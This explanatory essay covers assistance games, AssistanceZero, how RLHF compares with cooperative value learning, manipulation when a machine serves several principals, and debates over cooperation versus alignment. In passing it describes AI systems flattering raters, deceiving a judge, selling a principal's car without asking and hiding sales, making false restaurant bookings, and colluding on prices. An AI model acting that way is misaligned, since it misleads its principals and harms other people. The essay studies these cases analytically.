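| Those he has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those he had at the start | He may be unable to change his mind, or end up miserable |
| Those he would have had at each moment without the machine | It can't help him to develop better ones, and may still influence him |
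| Those he has at each moment, if the machine leaves their course unaltered | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those he has now, with no regard for the future | Quick manipulation still pays, and the machine can't plan |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Every set he might come to have, which must all rate an action at least as good as inaction | The only acceptable choice may be to do nothing |

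Limiting how far ahead a machine plans is not a general solution either. It rules out slow persuasion, but a misleading headline gets clicks immediately, and a system that plans only one step ahead won't account for people trusting it less afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no perfect rule exists but are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without one. I think this comparison is less reassuring than they hope. A friend who helps Derek has limited influence over him and usually knows when she is taking advantage of it. A machine that chooses much of what he reads could change him far more, and it would need some standard for when to hold back. An assistance game doesn't supply that standard, because it treats his preferences as facts for the machine to discover.

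### From ten goals to more than anyone could list

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with ten or so possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. A person tries to build a house from a blueprint, with help from an assistant that can't see the blueprint. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold any of nine materials or air. Both players gain 1 point when either one places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose 1 point when either does so incorrectly.

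Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the assistant tries things and repeats what scores well. Most of its early attempts to place or break blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. After careful tuning, which included rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, it built about 7 per cent of the house. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

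Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning, while an assistant doesn't know the goal or what the person will do next. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave their network four outputs:

1. which actions look promising
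2. how well the game is likely to go from here
3. how likely each material is at each position in the finished house
4. what the person will probably do next

The assistant uses the last two predictions to simulate how the game might continue after each of its possible actions, then picks an action that does well across these simulations. After the game, the training program compares the predictions with what happened and with the real blueprint, and adjusts the network.

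Training took far more games than people could play, so the assistant practised with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of which included an expert human helper, and compared eight ways of simulating a builder. Programs that tried to finish the house efficiently predicted people's actions very badly, and the assistants that practised with them performed worst. The best assistants practised with programs that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. Assuming that people are nearly rational therefore made the assistants clearly worse here, and a small amount of human data corrected much of the problem.

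Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others. One predicted what the person would do next and did it when confident, much as autocomplete does. The other started from the same predictions and then learned to imitate the expert helper, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The table gives averages over 1,000 houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with a simulated builder.

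| Assistant | House completed (%) | Builder's block actions | Share built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned imitation | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

In a study that followed, 16 people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying orders, alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

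This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, though the study was small. Houses are also unusually convenient goals. The training program had a complete blueprint of each one and could score every block, but nobody has a complete description of what a person wants from her career or her government.

### Comparison with learning from human feedback

Developers of language models usually teach them people's preferences through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People say which of two answers they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

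Reward models, like assistance games, infer what people want from what they choose. They commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))). Under this assumption, people make fewer mistakes when the difference in scores is large, as the fallible human does in the off-switch game. Both methods can go wrong if people's mistakes follow a different pattern.

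Training on human ratings differs from an assistance game in what the machine gains from a person's approval. A language model scores well if its answer looks good to the raters, so training may reward it for flattering them or sounding more certain than it should. Carroll and colleagues note that raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. In an assistance game, the machine's payoff depends on what the person wants, whether or not she is pleased, so it gains nothing by fooling her.

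The machine also has more reason to ask questions in an assistance game. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table "next Friday", and there is a 60 per cent chance that she means this week. A correct booking is worth 10, a wrong one is worth nothing, and asking subtracts 1 for the time it takes her. Guessing this week is worth 6 on average and asking is worth 9, so an assistant that shares her payoff will ask. If raters compare only single replies, the 60 per cent who meant this week may well prefer a completed booking to a question.

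These criticisms of human feedback come from people who are proposing a rival method. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with the full process of training on human feedback. They compared it with fine-tuned imitation, which is usually only the first stage, because they thought raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. Their results therefore don't show that assistance games are better for training language models.

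They do sketch how it might work. The hidden θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, another would learn to help, and a third would read the description and judge whether the task was done. In programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, some of which the user can't see. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

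In this scheme, the assistant would benefit from deceiving the judge but not the simulated user. The judge would have the advantage of knowing the task from the start. However, someone would have to write the tasks down, and the reason for learning values was that people can't write down everything they care about.

### Where the common interest comes from

Assistance games show that a machine can learn a person's values cooperatively, with the person teaching and the machine having good reason to learn. But the machine's payoff is defined to be the person's, so the two have what game theorists call pure common interest from the start.

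Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that AI systems, unlike human agents, are misaligned only because they don't know what the principal wants. Their reason is that if we could specify the right reward, we could program it in. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) likewise holds that an AI system has no inherent values, only objectives that people have programmed.

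That is a reasonable description of a machine whose goal its designers wrote by hand. It fits today's language models less well, because their goals come from training, and several different goals could explain the same good behaviour. The Minecraft assistant may have learned either to give people the house they want or to finish whatever looks like a house. It would score well with either goal unless someone wanted to build a ruin.

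The off-switch game shows what happens without the common interest. Suppose the assistant cares nothing for its principal and gains 5 from selling the car, perhaps because its developer rewarded completed sales. It gets 5 if it sells at once, but only 4 on average if it waits for her decision, because she allows the sale 80 per cent of the time. Its uncertainty about whether she wants to keep the car gives it no reason to wait, so it sells without asking. If it learned more about her values, it could use that knowledge to predict which sales to hide from her.

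Now suppose it also gives her payoff a weight of *w*. Selling at once is worth 5 + 4*w* to it, and waiting is worth 4 + 8*w*, so it waits if *w* is above ¼. The common interest can therefore be partial, but some has to exist before the game starts. Herrmann and colleagues, who study delegation to agents whose values are uncertain, likewise note that the cooperative approach assumes shared objectives.

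Training a system on assistance games might create some of that common interest, because the system is rewarded for helping. As with training on other cooperative games, the test is whether it still helps people when helping no longer earns a reward. The theory describes how a machine built to serve someone would learn what she wants, but not how developers can make a trained system want to serve her.

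## When many people's values must be reconciled

In an assistance game with one person, the person and the machine share a payoff, so the person has no reason to mislead it. When a machine serves several people who disagree, each of them may gain by misleading it about what they want.

Suppose Maya, Imran and Chloe share an office, and a machine sets the temperature. Maya wants 18 degrees, Imran wants 20 and Chloe wants 25. The machine asks each of them for a preferred temperature and sets the average, which is 21 if they all answer honestly. If Chloe says 37 instead, the average is (18 + 20 + 37)/3 = 25, which is what she wants.

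The others can exaggerate too. If the machine accepts any answer from 10 to 40 degrees, the only Nash equilibrium is for Maya and Imran to say 10 and for Chloe to say 40. The office ends up at 20 degrees, and none of them can improve on that by changing their own answer. But the machine has now recorded exaggerated preferences for all three.

### Rules that remove the reason to exaggerate

The machine could instead use the median, the middle answer of the three. If everyone is honest, the median is 20. Chloe can't raise it by saying 37, and saying anything below 20 would only make the office colder. Maya can't lower it by saying 10. So none of them can do better by lying, whatever the others say. This works because temperatures lie on a line and each person likes the office less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*.

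The median does not reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose Chloe has a circulation disorder, so each degree away from her favourite causes her 5 units of discomfort, compared with 1 for each of the others. At 20 degrees, their total discomfort is 2 + 0 + 25 = 27. At 25 degrees, it is 7 + 5 + 0 = 12. The machine could ask how much each degree matters to them, but then they would all have a reason to exaggerate.

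Economists' remedy for this is to charge each person for the discomfort their answer causes the others. Without Chloe, the machine could keep Maya and Imran's combined discomfort down to 2. At 25 degrees it is 12, so Chloe pays 10, which is worth it to her because the warmer office reduces her own discomfort by 25. If she were healthy and only pretending, she would pay 10 to reduce it by 5. But the remedy assumes that money means the same to everyone, and a rich colleague could buy a temperature she only slightly prefers.

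In most choices, the options also don't lie along a single line. Suppose nine neighbours vote on what to do with an empty plot. Four want a car park, three want a playground and two want a garden, with a playground as their second choice. The car park wins if everyone votes honestly, but the two who want a garden can get their second choice by misreporting their favourite as the playground, which then wins by five votes to four.

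A run-off between the two leading options would solve the problem here but create a similar one in some other vote. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that always pick one winner, leave at least three outcomes possible, and allow voters to have any preferences. Under any such rule, either a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, or one voter is a dictator who always gets their way. *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic* (2013) restates the theorem in formal logic.

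Opportunities to gain by misreporting are not limited to exceptional cases, either. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009) describes a result that applies to votes on three options, under rules that treat the options alike and are not close to dictatorships. Even a voter who misreports at random has some chance of gaining, and the guaranteed minimum chance falls only in inverse proportion to the number of voters.

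### Assistance games with several principals

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applied these results to machines that learn what people want. In its version of the assistance game, one machine serves several people, each with a private payoff. The people act first, which gives the machine evidence about what they like. The machine then tries to maximise the group's welfare, usually measured as the sum of everyone's payoffs.

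Gibbard's theorem applies if people care much more about what the machine will do than about their own earlier actions. Any procedure that doesn't use chance and that nobody can manipulate must either limit the machine to two outcomes or let one person decide. Adding chance doesn't help much. If the machine drew a name from a hat each morning and set that person's favourite temperature, nobody would have a reason to lie, but the office would be at 25 degrees one day in three.

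A second version of the paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), works out how someone would cheat a common kind of learning program. (Andrew Critch, who told the story of the automated firms, is one of them.) The program pools everyone's demonstrations and then behaves in a way that matches their average. With N people, the best way to mislead it is to aim for

demonstration = N × what you want the machine to do − the sum of everyone else's demonstrations

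For Chloe, this gives 3 × 25 − (18 + 20) = 37, the same false answer that worked on the thermostat. A computer can also find a good lie quickly in more complicated tasks, so people can't rely on cheating being too hard to work out. In a small simulated world, Fickinger and colleagues found that a person did best by misleading the machine when the other person wanted something quite different, but by being honest when their tastes overlapped.

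Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Suppose Maya, Imran and Chloe each spend the morning in a private room at a temperature they choose, and the machine sets their shared office to the average of those temperatures for the afternoon. Chloe prefers 25 degrees, but to get that in the afternoon she would have to spend the morning at 37. Each degree above 25 would add one degree of discomfort in the morning and remove only a third of a degree in the afternoon, so she does better by choosing 25.

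Fickinger and colleagues prove that no procedure is open to manipulation if people care enough about the direct results of their own actions. Even a little concern reduces the incentive to manipulate. With three voters, three options and a simple majority-style vote, one third of possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote strategically if they care only about the result. The fraction falls to one ninth if they care equally about their own choice.

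However, the remedy is weakest when a little teaching saves a lot of work, which is the main reason people want an AI assistant. If the machine used that one morning to set the temperature for the next hundred afternoons, each extra degree would save Chloe about 33 degrees of discomfort in all, so she would put up with the heat.

Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, and in less than a day pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers suggest this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. That is plausible, but people also hide sincere opinions at work, so Tay might have learned only what they considered safe to say.

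Even honest demonstrations may reveal too little. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that people take turns choosing, and that the machine grant a choice only if the person has not made it before. Since people prefer rewards sooner, they start with their favourite and work down, which reveals their whole ranking. The method's guarantee is loose, though, because in the worst case the best possible total may exceed the total the machine achieves on average by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

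### What to add up, and for whom

Even if everyone answered honestly, the machine would still need a rule for turning their answers into a temperature. The table shows the temperature that each of four reasonable rules would then set.

| Rule | If all three mind equally | If Chloe minds five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 21 | 21 |
| Median answer | 20 | 20 |
| Least total discomfort | 20 | 25 |
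| Least discomfort for whoever suffers most | 21.5 | 23.8 |

More data about the three of them would not settle which rule is right, because that is a moral question. A similar question arose in Sourbut and colleagues' delegation games, about how much weight each principal should get. In part of their analysis, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's payoffs across all the options add up to the same total. This stops anyone from getting extra weight by claiming to care more about everything, but one person's illness may then count for no more than another's mild preference.

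Somebody also has to decide whose preferences to include. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where a program learns from biased arrest records. People in heavily policed areas are the most affected by its predictions but have the least opportunity to correct the program. It could combine the preferences of police officers and city officials perfectly and still leave those residents out.

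### Agreeing on norms

Some philosophers and AI researchers think adding up preferences is the wrong approach. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this approach overlooks how contested people's values are and confuses judgements about one norm with overall preferences. A rater who marks one answer as more polite, for instance, may still think the other answer is better. The paper instead proposes many AI systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for that kind of system. A heating program and a medical adviser could then follow quite different norms, and neither would need a complete account of what humanity wants.

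This approach draws on *contractualism*, the view in moral philosophy that principles are justified if everyone could reasonably accept them. Gauthier's bargainers accept constraints only because they expect to gain from them. Contractualists instead look for principles that people can justify to one another, so the interests of someone with nothing to trade still count.

Maya, Imran and Chloe may never agree on a temperature, but they might agree on a rule for choosing one. Suppose they choose the rule before they know who will have which tastes or illness, and each thinks they are equally likely to end up in any of the three positions. With the median rule, each can expect 27/3 = 9 units of discomfort. With a rule that gives priority to medical need and sets 25 degrees, each can expect 12/3 = 4, so all three would choose the medical rule.

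In reality, Maya already knows that she is healthy and likes a cool office. The median rule causes her 2 units of discomfort and the medical rule causes her 7. She will accept the medical rule only if she cares whether she could justify the median rule to Chloe, and people often care less about that than contractualists want them to.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to agreeing on norms. If there are three or more possible rules, people can gain by misstating which ones they would accept. They may be less tempted to, because a rule covers many future cases and they don't know which side of each case they will be on. A more practical difficulty is that nobody can consult everyone affected whenever a system meets a new situation. The system or its developer will have to guess what people would agree to, and a developer may easily guess in its own favour.

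Norms also need institutions that enforce and revise them. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems and institutions together, using richer models of what people value. Suppose the owner of Maya's building pays the heating company for every unit of energy it saves. The company then has a reason to look for ways around any rule the occupants agree on, however well the machine understands them. To fix this, the owner would have to change the contract as well as the machine. The proposal seems right, but people disagree about what institutions should do just as they disagree about temperatures, so they would also have to decide collectively how to redesign the institutions and AI systems together.

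### Relations between people

A machine could give everyone an acceptable result and still change how people treat one another. Some philosophers use the term *social alignment* for the question of whether a technology supports or weakens people's ability to cooperate. Before the machine arrived, Maya might have swapped desks with Chloe, or Imran might have lent Chloe a heater. If the machine sets the temperature to the 20 degrees they would have settled on anyway, the result is the same, but they get less practice at accommodating one another.

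Something similar has happened in finance. Traders in the pits of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange used to deal face to face, so they had to think about reputation and returning favours. On an electronic exchange, a trader usually doesn't know who is on the other side of a deal, and the other party is often a program. Many more people can take part, but they form fewer relationships. Whether cooperation has increased depends on which kind one cares about.

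If people value good relations with their colleagues, an aligned machine should in principle take those relations into account. But damage to these relations might come from thousands of machines that each make a tiny difference, and from how people and institutions respond to them, so nobody would find it by examining one machine's goals. People also form some of their goals by working with others, and a machine can't learn a goal that nobody has formed yet. There is little direct evidence so far that AI weakens cooperation between people, and AI could also help by bringing together people who would never otherwise have met.

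### Putting coexistence first

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment researchers should start by asking "How can we live together?" They think the usual question, how to align AI with human values, wrongly assumes that there is one coherent set of values to find.

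They mainly challenge an assumption they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI system would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to the one about parallel lines in geometry, which mathematicians can accept or replace and still have a consistent theory. They also doubt that the convergence axiom is true, because some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think.

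The quilt in the title of Leibo and colleagues' paper comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities with different norms, and conventions, courts and habits of compromise stitch them together. People can obey a court ruling they dislike because they respect the court, fear punishment, benefit from the legal system or are used to obeying. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to fit into this arrangement by behaving as each setting requires. They also want communities to be able to adapt the systems to their own norms, those norms to keep changing as circumstances do, and authority over the systems to be spread across many bodies.

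Much of this advice is sensible whether or not people's values would eventually converge. Even if Maya, Imran and Chloe would agree after a thousand years of reflection, they still need to settle on a temperature today. An advocate of extrapolated volition can therefore accept most of the practical proposals while rejecting the philosophy behind them.

Deciding how to live together also requires values. A caste system can keep the peace for centuries, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that coercion can make a society stable. Judging such a society to be a bad way to live together requires a standard other than the absence of violent conflict. They appeal to widely held norms about fair procedure and to the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these as principles that people defend for practical reasons, not as timeless truths. Whatever their foundation, an AI system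 would have to respect these values. Otherwise, a community could customise its system to silence its own dissidents.

Leibo and colleagues assume that some misalignment will always remain, and they want to stop it from causing violent instability. But a system that no longer needed people could ignore their institutions. Spreading power widely might prevent any system from becoming that independent, and they treat power-seeking AI as part of a general problem of concentrated power. If a system did become that independent, how it treated people would again depend on its values.

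### Optimising for a world that reacts

Leibo and Vezhnevets take the argument further with Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. In the stag hunt between Rosa and the farm system, for example, cooperation would be whatever leads them to dig the channel together instead of staying at home. Even competition can be part of cooperation in this sense, if it helps a society reach a better equilibrium.

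Some researchers call AI research *solipsistic* because developers usually treat the world as if it did not react to their systems. Developers train a system on fixed data, adjust it with a fixed reward model and test it on fixed benchmarks. After release, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response, so the system no longer operates in the conditions it was trained for.

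In one of the paper's scenarios, three AI booking systems compete for restaurant tables in San Francisco. They make false bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables stand empty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each user has a 60 per cent chance of getting a table if no system makes false bookings. Judging by old records, a system can raise its own users' chance to 90 per cent by making false bookings. But the restaurants' response lowers everyone's chance by 20 percentage points for each system that makes them.

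| Assistants making false bookings | Chance for their users (%) | Chance for other users (%) | Sum over the three assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 | 180 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 150 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 30 | – | 90 |

Each assistant did well in tests on the old records, but if all three make false bookings, their users' chance falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Trivedi and colleagues call the difference between the expected 90 per cent and the actual 30 per cent the *train-test-deploy gap*.

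They also make the stronger claim that this kind of optimisation is *self-undermining*, which means that improving a system's performance on old data makes its real performance worse. The real change has two parts:

real change = change if nobody reacts + change caused by others' reactions

When only one assistant makes false bookings, the real change is 30 − 20 = 10 points. Its users do less well than the tests predicted but still better than before, so the method is not self-undermining. If the restaurants' response took away 40 points instead of 20, the change would be 30 − 40 = −10, and the method would be self-undermining. With the original numbers, the three assistants are in an ordinary social dilemma.

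Trivedi and colleagues prove that optimisation is self-undermining when other parties' reactions hurt the system more than the optimisation directly helps it. This comes close to restating the definition, and it doesn't establish how often reactions are that large. Reactions can also help. For example, if an assistant always cancelled unwanted bookings promptly, restaurants might set aside more tables for its users.

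The property also does not cover every bad equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs adapted to each other and made more profit at customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues rightly count this as a bad equilibrium, but the programs did not undermine themselves.

Some real cases are closer to their description. Search engines and people who try to manipulate the rankings have been adapting to each other for decades. On electricity grids, automatic devices may all switch on when the price drops and so create a new peak in demand. But the paper's argument about superintelligence depends on the problem growing as AI systems become more capable, and the paper reports no experiment of its own on whether it does. Researchers could test this by putting increasingly well-trained booking assistants in a simulated city where restaurants and rival assistants keep learning. If the assistants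 that did best on old records got fewer tables in the city, that would support the claim. Trivedi and colleagues themselves call for tests with opponents that adapt, though they warn that the results will depend on how realistic those opponents are.

### Whether a capable system could predict the reactions

Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater capability alone would not let a system foresee how others will react and plan for it, because wide deployment creates situations with no precedent, people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and there are too many combinations of responses to model.

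These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that prediction is impossible. A forecaster who understands how people react can sometimes find a forecast that will still be true after they have heard it. The deeper problem is that there may be more than one such forecast. Suppose depositors will leave their money in a bank if they expect others to, but will rush to withdraw it if they expect a run. A widely trusted AI system will then be right whether it forecasts a run or calm. Accuracy is no reason to publish one forecast instead of the other, but the system's choice will decide what happens to the bank.

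Trivedi and colleagues also argue that an open society should not let a system make such choices alone, however well it predicts. People need to be able to challenge a decision, contribute what they know and demand reasons. Otherwise, they may resist or evade the decision, even if it was technically correct. This argument is stronger than the one about prediction because it doesn't depend on limits that a future system might overcome.

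### What a well-aligned system could do alone

Trivedi and colleagues say that an aligned system can make things worse, where "aligned" means aligned with its *specification*, even if that specification includes values. A defender of alignment can reply that the specification was wrong. People don't want a city full of empty restaurant tables, so a booking assistant aligned with their considered values would consider collective effects. Christiano made a similar reply to Critch about firms that use up the oxygen.

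The reply succeeds as an objection to the paper's description of alignment, but it doesn't show that one aligned system would be enough. Suppose all three assistants are making false bookings, and a developer aligns one of them with the interests of everyone in the city. That assistant stops, which raises the sum from 90 to 120. But its own users' chance of a table falls from 30 to 20 per cent, and some of them may switch to a rival. The sum returns to 180 only if the other two assistants also stop, through alignment, agreement or regulation.

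If developers aligned all three assistants with everyone's interests, this dilemma would disappear, but the assistants might still fail to coordinate. Suppose there are too few tables on Fridays, and either a lottery or a waiting list would be fair. If one assistant expects a lottery and another a waiting list, they can leave tables empty even though both are aligned with the whole city's interests. To avoid this, they need a shared rule as well as good values.

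One powerful system could avoid all this by taking over every booking. Some researchers think a single well-aligned system would be easier to make safe than many competing ones. Trivedi and colleagues answer that it would still have to deal with people and institutions that react to it, and that no other system could compensate if its alignment were slightly wrong. A defender of the single system could reply that people's considered values probably include having a say in how they live, so a truly aligned system would consult them before taking over anything. Legitimacy would then be part of alignment. But consulting people requires a procedure for reaching a decision when they disagree.

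### Who decides which equilibrium is better

Trivedi and colleagues measure the risk of deploying a system by how far it could lower social welfare when it moves society from one equilibrium to another. They take the measure of welfare as given, and mention both the sum of everyone's payoffs and the payoff of the worst-off person. Suppose the booking assistants, which give everyone a 60 per cent chance of a table, could settle into a different equilibrium, in which users of an expensive assistant always get a table and users of the other two have chances of 90 and 10 per cent. The sum would rise from 180 to 200, but the worst-off users' chance would fall from 60 to 10 per cent, so whether society should move depends on which measure is used. Selecting "beneficial" equilibria therefore requires answering a question about values that the focus on cooperation was supposed to make less central.

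Even if a fair process rather than a formula should settle how to reconcile people's values, people still have to choose the process, including who takes part and which rights no vote can remove. If there are three or more equilibria to choose from, some voters can gain by misreporting what they want. The choice of participants matters even more if AI systems take part on their own behalf, since a company could run a thousand copies of its assistant and claim a thousand votes.

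Part of the dispute is about definitions. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups, and LaCroix treats it as a matter of governance. These definitions already include much of what Trivedi and colleagues call cooperation.

People still disagree about whether cooperation or alignment should come first. The case for cooperation is that people with different values need an acceptable way of deciding before anyone can say what a shared machine should do. The case for alignment is that their decision protects them only if the machine abides by it. Maya, Imran and Chloe can agree that medical need comes first and review the rule every winter, but they still need a machine that follows it when nobody is checking the thermostat.
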